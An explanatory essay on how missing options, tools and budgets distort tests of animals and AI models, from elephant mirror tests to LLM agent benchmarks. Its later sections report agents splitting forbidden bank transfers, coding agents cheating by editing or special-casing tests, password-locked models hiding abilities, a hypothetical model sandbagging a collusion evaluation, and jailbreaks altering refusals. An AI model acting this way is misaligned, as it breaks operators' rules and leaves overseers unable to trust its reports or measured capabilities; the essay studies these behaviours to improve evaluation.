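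Neither of the two females moved the tub in 28 sessions. Yet when the 33-year-old, Kandula's mother, was an adolescent, keepers had several times seen her move objects, unprompted, and stand on them to reach things. She may have lost the habit, disliked the tub or not cared enough about the fruit, and the sessions cannot show which.

Researchers still dispute what to call Kandula's achievement. Foerder and colleagues call it insight because it came suddenly and without visible trial and error. Epstein (1984), in *Insight in the Pigeon*, had set pigeons a similar problem, with a small box and a toy banana to peck. Birds that had learned to climb, peck and push the box towards a target solved it efficiently, in a way that looked much like human problem-solving, while birds that had learned only to climb and peck did not push the box. Kandula, too, had previously pushed objects and had been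 trained to stand on a tub. *The irreconcilability of insight*, a review from 2024, collects conflicting definitions of the term. Some require a sudden new solution, while another treats insight as the spontaneous joining of behaviours already learned. Whichever definition is used, the redesigned test showed that an elephant can fetch an object to stand on to reach food.

### Elephants at the mirror

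In the mark test, a researcher puts a mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to touch the mark, researchers take this as a sign that it recognises itself. Two Asian elephants had failed an early version in which the mirror was fairly small and well out of reach of their trunks. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, suspected that the mirror's size mattered and that an animal needs to explore the surface to learn what a mirror is. They built a mirror 244 centimetres square, sturdy enough for elephants to touch, and installed it in a yard at the Bronx Zoo for three adult females.

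All three investigated the mirror. They spent between 19 and 50 per cent of their time close to it when it was open and at most about 3 per cent when it was covered, so the reflection attracted them rather than the presence of a new object in the yard. They also did things in front of it that nobody saw them do elsewhere, such as when one used her trunk to draw her ear slowly towards the glass.

The team then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross, in paint of nearly the same composition, on the other. An elephant who detected the paint by smell or feel should have touched both. One, Happy, touched her head 12 times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, always on or near the visible cross. If each touch were equally likely to land on either side, all 12 would land on that side about once in 4,000 tries, although touches in a single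 bout are hardly independent. The other two elephants touched neither cross. Happy touched neither on two later days of marking, and no elephant passed when the team tried again two months afterwards.

The evidence from the mark test therefore comes from one elephant on one day. The researchers could not run a control in which an elephant wore the visible mark while the mirror was covered, because they could not separate the animals and a companion might have drawn attention to the mark. They also never gave these three elephants the mark test with a small, distant mirror, so the comparison with the earlier failure involves different animals as well as a different mirror.

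Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, later tested elephants without a mirror or paint. Each elephant stood on a mat and picked up a stick tied to it, but had to take its weight off the mat before it could hand over the stick. Elephants stepped off more often in this condition than in controls where stepping off was unnecessary. This is evidence of body awareness, though it leaves open whether elephants recognise their reflection. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, still list Asian elephants among the species with evidence of mirror self-recognition. However, according to Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, most studies of this kind used very few animals, all captive, and had no control condition. They ran 135 mark tests on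 51 wild baboons.

Failures on the mark test are hard to interpret even in humans. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites a study in which only two of 82 children in rural Kenya passed or paid any attention to the mark, perhaps because of culture or little early experience of mirrors. If all 82 had a sense of self, a failure by another such child would lower the odds that the child has one by only about 2 per cent.

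### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists describe the gap in these cases as one between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers, who know the grammar, still make slips and lose track of long sentences because their memory and attention are limited.

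Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends the same distinction for comparing people with AI systems, and gives infants as an example. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, even if they know that things fall. In a test that required only looking, infants stared longer at objects floating in the air than at objects resting on a surface, as though the floating ones surprised them.

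Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison fair: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task suited to it. The second is most relevant to missing options. Image-recognition networks that had to pick a label from a fixed list had confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The mistake seemed absurd, but the networks could not answer "stripes on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, so part of the difference between human and machine came from the allowed answers.

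Researchers who compare machines with people also need to test the people under the same conditions. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that researchers who only assume what people would do can overestimate human competence and score machines against that inflated standard.

Competence is close to what an evaluator calls a capability. It is fair to help an animal in a test of competence by providing raisins, a large mirror or a string within reach, because the animal still has to remember, recognise itself or pull the string. In a test of generosity, similar help could create a strong situation in which everyone gives.

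### When is it fair to blame the test?

A researcher who credits the animal for every success but blames the test for every failure can never show that the animal lacks the trait. Plotnik and colleagues come close to this when they explain their elephants' later failures. They point out that apes lose interest in a mark within minutes, and that an elephant that throws dust over itself may not care about a spot of paint. Both suggestions are plausible, but they could have explained a failure by Happy on the first day just as well.

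Their claim about the mirror is better supported because they made it before running the test. They named two features of the earlier test and changed them, and the result could have proved them wrong. The infant studies worked in the same way. If poor hand control was the obstacle, a task that didn't require hands should reveal the infants' knowledge, and it did. The trunk explanation for Kandula's behaviour came after the result and still needs to be tested, for example with a tool that leaves the tip of the trunk free.

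A prediction also has to be tested on the right animals. Duane Rumbaugh and a colleague suspected that gibbons did badly on some learning problems because the objects lay behind clear plastic and tree-dwelling animals look at whatever is nearest. In 1969 they placed wire mesh either behind or in front of the objects. Mesh behind the objects made almost no difference, but mesh in front lowered the scores of all four chimpanzees, two of three orangutans and one of three gorillas. The experiment showed that a distraction in the foreground can hide what an ape has learned, but it included no gibbons, so the explanation for their poor results remained a guess.

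Other redesigned tests have supported the conclusion that an animal lacks an ability. Chimpanzees brought up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract might have been the only reason. As Firestone recounts, researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never its grammar. Firestone finds a similar case among image-recognition networks. Nine networks could learn to judge whether two shapes touched, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. A restricted list of labels could not explain the failure, because the task had only two possible answers, and the researchers had ruled out poor visual acuity.

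In these cases the failure persisted after researchers removed an obvious obstacle, which makes it more likely that the ability was really missing. But such a failure does not show that a whole species lacks the ability. Kandula's success with the cube proves that at least one elephant can solve the problem, but Nim's failure does not rule out that another chimpanzee, or another teacher, might have done better.

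## Experiments that add or remove an option

The gibbons' raised strings and the elephant's cube gave each animal something it could use, but researchers seldom changed only one thing at a time. When Kandula the elephant got his cube, the yard and the position of the fruit were also different. With a language model, an experimenter can run the same task twice, with no memory of the first run, and change only the available actions or answers. In practice the instructions usually change too, to tell the model about the new option, which makes the results harder to interpret.

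### A bank with and without a transfer tool

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, simulated a bank whose rules forbid any single transfer above $1,000 and also forbid splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. They used three set-ups. In the first, the model could only reply in text. In the second, it had a tool that moved money, and the simulation let forbidden transfers go through. In the third, it had the same tool, but the simulation blocked forbidden transfers. They tested two models on five kinds of request, with 50 requests of each kind, in all three set-ups, for a total of 1,500 runs.

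The requests were routine business, with no attempt to trick the model into breaking a rule, though four of the five kinds added a complication. With the tool, the models made or attempted forbidden transfers at these rates:

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Calls the transfer an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
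| Claims administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

When Llama 3.1 could only write text, none of its answers broke the rules. Yu and colleagues report that its violation rate rose from zero to as much as 85 per cent when it had tools, and they conclude that access to tools drives the violations. But the text-only test gave the model no way to move money, so it could not have recorded a forbidden transfer. The paper itself calls such violations "not applicable by design" in that test. It could record only forbidden advice, such as a suggestion to split the payment. The two rates measure different acts, so the difference between them does not show how much the tools changed Llama's behaviour.

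The experiment shows that a refusal in text is poor evidence of restraint with a tool. In one example, the model replied in text to a request to move $2,000 by saying that this exceeded the limit. When it had the tool, in the permissive bank, it sent $1,000 twice. The experiment doesn't settle whether the tool revealed an existing tendency or created a new one. A further test could help to decide this by having the model write out the transfer order it would submit, with the order connected to nothing, and counting the forbidden orders. If Llama wrote forbidden orders about as often as it sent them, the tool would only have revealed an existing tendency.

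Llama also looked safer than Mistral in the text-only answers, but with the tool it had the higher violation rate on four of the five kinds of request. In the paper's results, Mistral's written answers broke the rules in 18 per cent of the arithmetic and emergency requests and 2 per cent of those claiming authority, although the abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models.

No forbidden transfer can go through at the blocking bank, so every model would have zero completed violations, and the evaluator has to count attempts instead. For Llama's arithmetic requests, Yu and colleagues report attempts in 82 per cent of cases and completed violations in 41 per cent. They infer that safeguards were hiding about half of the model's unsafe behaviour.

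Counting attempts is sensible, but these two figures only weakly support the inference. The 41 per cent comes from the permissive bank, which blocked nothing, so blocking cannot explain why it is lower. The difference may come from the divisor. The paper reports 100 cases, but each bank received only 50 arithmetic requests. If 41 of the 50 runs in the permissive bank ended in a forbidden transfer, the true rate there was 82 per cent, the same as the rate of attempts. The rate comes out as 41 per cent only if the divisor includes the 50 runs in the blocking bank, where no violation could be completed. The published figures are not enough to tell whether this happened.

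The experiment tested only two models, and both were well behind the leading systems by 2026. The requests were also stress tests in a single kind of task, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often current agents break spending rules.

### A one-word message before the hunt

An option can also be a way to communicate with other agents. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had language models play a four-player Stag Hunt, a game about whether players can rely on one another. Each player secretly chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3.

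Madmoun and Lahlou found that groups of four different models never cooperated when the players could not communicate. When each player could broadcast one non-binding word before choosing, the cooperation rate rose to 96.7 per cent. The players soon settled on "stag", which made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds.

The payoffs suggest that the channel did something other than bring out a hidden willingness to cooperate. A hare is worth 3 points whatever the others do, while a stag is worth 10 only if all three of the others hunt it too. Hunting the stag therefore earns more points on average only when the chance of that is above 30 per cent. If the other players choose independently, each must be at least 67 per cent likely to hunt the stag, because 0.67³ is about 0.30. Players who want to cooperate but doubt the others should still hunt hares, so we would expect a zero in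 the silent game from them as well as from unwilling players.

The 96.7 per cent is no better as a measure of goodwill, because even a purely selfish agent will hunt the stag once it expects three stag hunters, since doing so earns 10 points instead of 3. Every agent had instructions that its sole objective was to maximise its own score. The channel let the agents coordinate by giving them a reason to expect the others to hunt the stag.

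Two other results fit this reading. When the group consisted of two pairs of models, each pair from one family, cooperation was already 52.2 per cent without messages, perhaps because related models play alike and so coordinate more often by chance. Messages raised it to 100 per cent. Madmoun and Lahlou also allowed messages in a public goods game, where players put tokens into a shared pot that the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among the four. Each token given returns only 0.4 to the giver, so in this game cooperating does leave the giver with fewer tokens. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They explain that agents who signalled good intentions became targets for exploitation and for the fines that players could pay to impose on one another.

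That rise to 71 per cent is the study's best evidence of a willingness to give something up, though fear of fines is a selfish reason to contribute. When the game multiplied the pot by 4 instead, each token returned in full to its giver. Contributions with messages then reached 100 per cent, but a selfish player loses nothing by contributing under that rule. Madmoun and Lahlou say that results from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview confirm their findings, but those models played this version, not the Stag Hunt.

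The channel also came with extra instructions. When agents wrote a message, the prompt gave their goal as sending a word that would help them coordinate. When they made their choice, the prompt included a question about whether the others' words signalled an intent to cooperate. Agents in the silent game read neither sentence. A matched control would keep both sentences but replace the delivered words with random ones.

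How misleading the silent game is depends on the trait being tested. A test that keeps agents silent reveals very little about whether they would act together at work, where they can exchange messages. To learn whether they would make sacrifices for one another, an evaluator needs a game in which agents must give something up to cooperate, whether or not they can communicate.

### Room for "I don't know"

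A test also limits a model through the answers it accepts or rewards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth gave partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, an answer with probability p of being correct scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is never the worse strategy, however small p is. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

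On most of these benchmarks a model can still write "I don't know", but the scorer records it as a wrong answer, so the score doesn't distinguish honest abstention from error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument further, using the example of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

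Their remedy is to state the marking scheme in the question. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. In a trial, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

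In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the effect of stating the stakes from the effect of offering abstention as an explicit reply. Moon gave 500 factual questions to twelve versions of four small open models. The main prompt stated a confidence threshold and told the models to abstain below it. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

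The added line supplies a ready-made way to abstain and also forbids longer replies. Moon's results with other wordings suggest that the way to abstain matters more. Abstention fell to 9 per cent with a line that only asked for brevity, and was 55 per cent with one that permitted abstention but set no threshold.

The models were mostly just declining to answer, though an evaluator who saw only the 91 per cent might praise them for knowing their limits. With the line and a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, although it had got 32 per cent of those right when it had to answer. Moon compared the models' own decisions with a simple external rule based on each model's estimate of whether its answer was correct, adjusted against known results. At the same threshold, the rule answered 46 per cent of questions and got 71 per cent of those right, while the models with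 the added line answered 7 per cent. The models didn't use the available information that would have improved their choices. These were small models, and the frontier models in the trial by Kalai and colleagues did respond to the threshold, so the failure to respond to stakes may not extend to larger systems. The added line had a weaker effect on some of the larger open models that Moon tried, raising Phi-4's abstention, for example, from 16 to 40 per cent.

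In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured both the harm and the benefit of offering the option. They took multiple-choice questions about a passage of text, deleted the correct answer from some of them, and checked whether models detected the deletion. In one format, five questions shared a single long list of answers, and the instructions allowed a model to assign "none" to a question. In the other, each question had its own short list that included "none of these".

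With the printed option, all eleven models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions. Qwen3-8B answered 99.8 per cent of them in the first format and 45.7 per cent in the second. But ten of the eleven models also declined more of the answerable questions, and Qwen3-8B went from declining none of these to declining 18.9 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash changed much less, answering 16.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions in the first format and 10.3 per cent in the second, and was the only model that did not decline more of the answerable ones. The comparison is imperfect because the shared list is also longer and harder to search. Eltahir and colleagues conclude that an abstention rate means little unless the evaluator reports the format used.

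In ordinary use, questions don't come with a "none of these" option. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models in that situation with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Models could reply freely, and a language model scored the replies, matching human judgement 88 per cent of the time. It counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the missing fact. Most of the 20 models still often gave a definite answer. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the models they came from.

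Here a low rate of abstention is a real finding about how these models reply to people, because the models could abstain, the question called for it, and the scorer would have counted it. The models may still have been able to recognise an unanswerable question. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer, and that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

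### Two values, or two values and "it depends"

Tests of a model's values often offer only two answers. A researcher asks whether truthfulness or privacy matters more, then presents dilemmas in which the two conflict and sees which action the model picks. If the model favours one value when asked directly and the other in the dilemmas, the researcher reports a gap between its stated and revealed preferences.

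Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much this gap depends on the permitted answers. They measured 24 models' preferences among 16 values, using direct comparisons for stated preferences and 3,000 dilemmas for revealed ones. In the forced version, a model had to choose one side, while in the expanded version it could also answer that both sides were equal or that it depended on the circumstances. They ranked the values once by stated preference and once by revealed preference, leaving out neutral answers, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. This is 1 if the lists agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

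When both parts forced a choice, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2, which looks as if the model does not act on its declared values. When only the direct comparisons allowed neutral answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7, and it rose for most other models too. This is probably because forced comparisons include many near-ties, where the model's choice means little. Allowing neutral answers removes those near-ties, so the ranking is based on firmer preferences.

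When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Many models chose a neutral answer in most dilemmas, and Mahajan and colleagues excluded any that did so more than 99 per cent of the time. If a model takes a side in 5 per cent of the 3,000 dilemmas, that leaves 150 decisions to rank 16 values, which form 120 different pairs. A ranking from so few decisions is mostly noise and would not correlate with anything, so the low correlations do not show that the models' actions contradict their values. As with the suite of a thousand office tasks that contained only a few irreversible steps, the number of dilemmas overstates the number of informative ones.

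The answer options also affected whether stated and revealed preferences appeared to agree more closely in more capable models. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the rank correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58 when only the direct comparisons allowed neutral answers. It was −0.2 with forced choices throughout and −0.04 with neutral answers allowed throughout, neither distinguishable from zero.

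Adding neutral answers doesn't straightforwardly reveal a model's true values. An explicit "it depends" encourages a model to avoid a hard question, much as the printed "I abstain" did. Some jobs also have no neutral option. An agent monitoring a clinical trial either reports a suspicious result or doesn't, and answering "it depends" amounts to not reporting it. A forced choice is better suited to predicting what that agent will do than to finding out whether it has a settled preference.

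### A way out of the conversation

A chatbot normally has to reply to every message. It can refuse a request, but the user can send another, so a test that uses ordinary chat cannot show whether a model would leave if it could. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave: a tool that ends the conversation, a phrase the model can write to end it, and a question, inserted after a reply, that asks whether the model wants to continue. They did this partly out of concern for the welfare of AI systems, which might turn out to have interests that matter morally.

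Three open models continued real conversations between people and earlier chatbots. The models left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues think these figures are too high. A different model had written the earlier replies in each transcript, and in separate tests such replies raised the rate of leaving by a factor of up to four. False exits inflated the rate for the inserted-question method by a further 22 per cent. After correcting for both, they estimate that models would leave 0.06 to 7 per cent of conversations in real use.

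A range that wide for the same three models shows that adding an exit is not enough to measure a stable tendency to leave. Both the rate of leaving and the conversations that models left varied across the three methods. The inserted question directly raises the idea of leaving, and the order of "continue" and "leave" affected the answer. The tool and the phrase avoid this, but the model reads about them only once, at the start, and may no longer take them into account many messages later.

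Still, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models left without refusing in up to 13 per cent of the real conversations, which a count of refusals would miss. (For the tool and the phrase, they approximated this by multiplying the rate of leaving by the rate of not refusing, because a model that leaves may write nothing else.) The difference was larger with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. These tended to make two Qwen models refuse less and leave more. On a set of 1,630 prompts, most of them harmful requests, the jailbroken models left without refusing up to 34 per cent of the time, compared with at most 2 per cent without the jailbreaks. An evaluator who counted only refusals might think the jailbreak had removed the models' resistance. But jailbreaks also made models leave some real conversations, so some of the exits may have been a response to the jailbreak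 rather than the harmful request.

A model may also have a way to leave a conversation but be allowed to use it only rarely. Since 2025 Anthropic has given Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations. Under its instructions, Claude may use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user and a warning, and must not use it when someone may be at risk of self-harm. If Claude seldom uses the tool, that may reflect these instructions more than any willingness to stay.

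### When the missing option is the honest one

In the bank, the missing tool made Llama look better than it was, but a missing option can also make a model look worse. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written descriptions. For instance, if the description implies that a function should return 2, an altered test requires 3. The researchers told the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct program therefore fails, and the agent can pass only by breaking these instructions.

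On 349 tasks adapted from real software repairs, with contradictory tests added, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time and OpenAI's earlier model o3 49 per cent. But the set-up gave the agents no way to follow the instruction to stop. After each failed submission, an agent received a report of the failure and had to carry on for a fixed number of turns.

Zhong and colleagues then added an exit. An agent that found an error in the task could submit a set phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9 per cent and o3's to 12 per cent. Five sixths of GPT-5's cheating had depended on having no working way to report the problem. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time without the exit, changed much less. The three models had looked alike in the original scores, and their difference appeared only when the exit was added.

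Some of the fall in cheating may have other causes. An agent that ends its run early has fewer turns in which to cheat, but this probably explains little, because allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate across all the models only from 33 to 38 per cent. The instruction about the exit also reminded agents that a task might be faulty, and such reminders can have a large effect. On a second set of tasks, taken from programming contests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1 per cent of the time under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. An experimenter could separate the effect of the reminder from that of the exit by giving all agents the same warning about faulty tasks but offering only some of them a phrase that ends the run.

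Neither 54 nor 9 per cent is the correct figure for GPT-5 in general. A company that leaves the agent running overnight until every test passes recreates the conditions that produced the 54 per cent figure, while a programmer who sits beside the agent and answers its questions is closer to the conditions that produced the 9 per cent figure.

Zhong and colleagues also removed opportunities to cheat. When they hid the tests, agents had almost no chance to tailor a program to a faulty test, and cheating fell to nearly zero. The agents also did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, cheating fell most for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used other methods that read-only access did not prevent, such as writing a program that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

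## Capability tests: what happens when tools, budget or access are missing

A missing option nearly always makes a model look weaker than it is in a capability test, whereas in a propensity test it can make the model look better or worse. A model that fails to multiply two twenty-digit numbers in plain text may succeed with a calculator. A correct answer may be longer than the test allows, or take six hours when the evaluator stops the run after two. An agent told to break into a database may start on a machine with no route to it, and some test problems have no solution.

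A model's score also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. If a model succeeds on one independent attempt in ten, it scores 10 per cent with a single attempt and about 65 per cent with ten attempts when any success counts. The single-attempt score is more relevant to a job where the first mistake is final, and the ten-attempt score to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

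In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), whose results some readers took as proof that language models cannot reason. The paper tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size could be increased without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

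The models had no tools and had to list every move, and a program checked the list. They did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were far from their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

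In a reply the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test. The clearest error was in River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat seats three. The original experiments included such cases and counted them as failures. Any solver would have scored zero on them, so they provide no evidence about the models.

Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to five pairs or fewer. They point out that most of their models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings, so the impossible cases do not explain the collapse. But the failure may have been specific to those models. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and the model reliably solved some with as many as 100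 pairs. Those versions are easier than they sound because the boat has four seats, so two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where there are few valid solutions.

Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. Each move takes about 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and a list for 13 takes about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that the main models could produce. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the sizes above 12 from their revised paper. But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen answers that models choose to cut long lists short, and one model did write that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. This could explain unfinished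 lists but not wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last had ended, so no single answer was long. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. It had also written out nearly 200 correct crossings for the 100 pairs. Output length was therefore not the main obstacle, at least for this model.

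A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse abruptly without a sudden loss of ability. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) note in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that a model that gets each move right with probability p completes a list of L moves with probability of roughly p to the power L. With p at 99 per cent, it would solve five disks 73 per cent of the time, seven disks 28 per cent, eight disks 8 per cent, and ten disks almost never. A small, constant error rate therefore explains much of the collapse. It doesn't explain all of it, because a constant rate would not depend on the number of disks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

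Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, rather than the moves themselves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of those that had collapsed, were almost always right, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. That is a fair objection, but their own results also suggest that knowing the method was not the difficulty. When they put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

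These models most likely had a method for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out by hand for hundreds of moves. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on the definition. Someone who wants to predict what an agent will do at work needs to know whether it will have a programming tool. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models also broke down on problems that needed many exact steps, but much less when they could run code.

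Results for newer models are mixed. Utsho and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and report that accuracy still drops sharply beyond a certain puzzle size. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at block-stacking, and that the length of its working grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan. Shojaee and colleagues had seen models write less as the puzzles got harder, but the Gemini 3 Pro result shows that not all reasoning models do this.

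### Recovering an ability that is known to be there

Nobody in the puzzle dispute knew in advance what the models could do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities they knew the model had. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so an evaluator without the password would see only the weak performance. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and measured the elicitation gap by comparing the result with the model's score when given the password.

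The researchers mainly used fine-tuning, or further training on examples. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one type of problem also recovered performance on others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

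Models recovered less of their hidden ability when the training examples were worse. Those trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed it but didn't reach their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. On a task that involved explaining errors in code, models remained far below their hidden level even with good examples. Without good examples, reinforcement learning (the model tries answers and training rewards the better ones) could still recover most of the ability, as long as some of the model's starting attempts succeeded.

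These results are encouraging for evaluators who can write good answers themselves, but they are weaker evidence about abilities that exceed those of the people writing the examples. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and their weakness came from a training procedure whose effects may be easy to undo with further training. Greenblatt and colleagues add that this kind of fine-tuning does not help estimate what a model would gain from tools.

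### When a score becomes an upper bound

Success on a capability test shows that a model can do at least what the test required. Safety decisions usually need an upper limit instead, a claim that the model will not do more than a certain amount of harm once people are using it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an analysis published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what must be true for a test score to support such a claim.

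The evaluators' testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model, so they must be at least as good as those people at getting results out of it. A hundred full-time testers probably outmatch a lone attacker, but they do not outmatch everyone who might work on an openly released model over several years.

The harder problem is that the model might do worse in the test than in use, whether on purpose or not. Developers can respond by fine-tuning it on the dangerous task, but this supports an upper bound on its capability only under three assumptions. First, a model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks, because otherwise training has nothing to correct. Second, underperforming must lower its reward during training. Third, training must then remove the underperformance. The password experiments bear mostly on the third assumption.

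The analysis illustrates how the first can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five, which include the only task about colluding with another AI system. A model that holds back only on collusion would do its best throughout training and then fail the collusion task. The developer would see a low score even though the elicitation effort had looked thorough.

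The assumption about reward can fail without any intent to deceive. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. If a developer trains an agent to copy the way people work, the training may reward it for doing worse than it would have done by its own methods, which would make a supposed upper bound too low.

All of this applies only while the model's tools, budget and access stay the same. If a company later connects the agent to the internet or gives it ten times the running time, the old score is no longer an upper limit on what it can do, even if every assumption held on the day of the test. The analysis recommends repeating the evaluation as tools and methods improve. Thorough fine-tuning is not a substitute for repeating it.

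### Budgets that agents leave unspent

An agent given a large budget may not use all of it. In experiments from June 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote instructions for a poem-writing model, aiming for poems that a hidden judge would rate highly. The agent had a fixed budget for getting sample poems scored. The larger this budget was, the smaller the share the agent used before submitting its work, so the stated budget increasingly overstated the effort behind the result.

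Two changes together roughly doubled the final score at every budget. One was to add a note with general advice on how to search and a statement that the task was learnable and near-perfect scores were possible. The other was to replace the agent with a fresh copy whenever it tried to finish, and give the copy the old agent's files and a summary. Merely refusing to accept the work until the agent had used 95 per cent of the budget helped much less, because agents used up the remainder by rescoring the same instructions in large batches. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the sentence about learnability alone raised the normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412.

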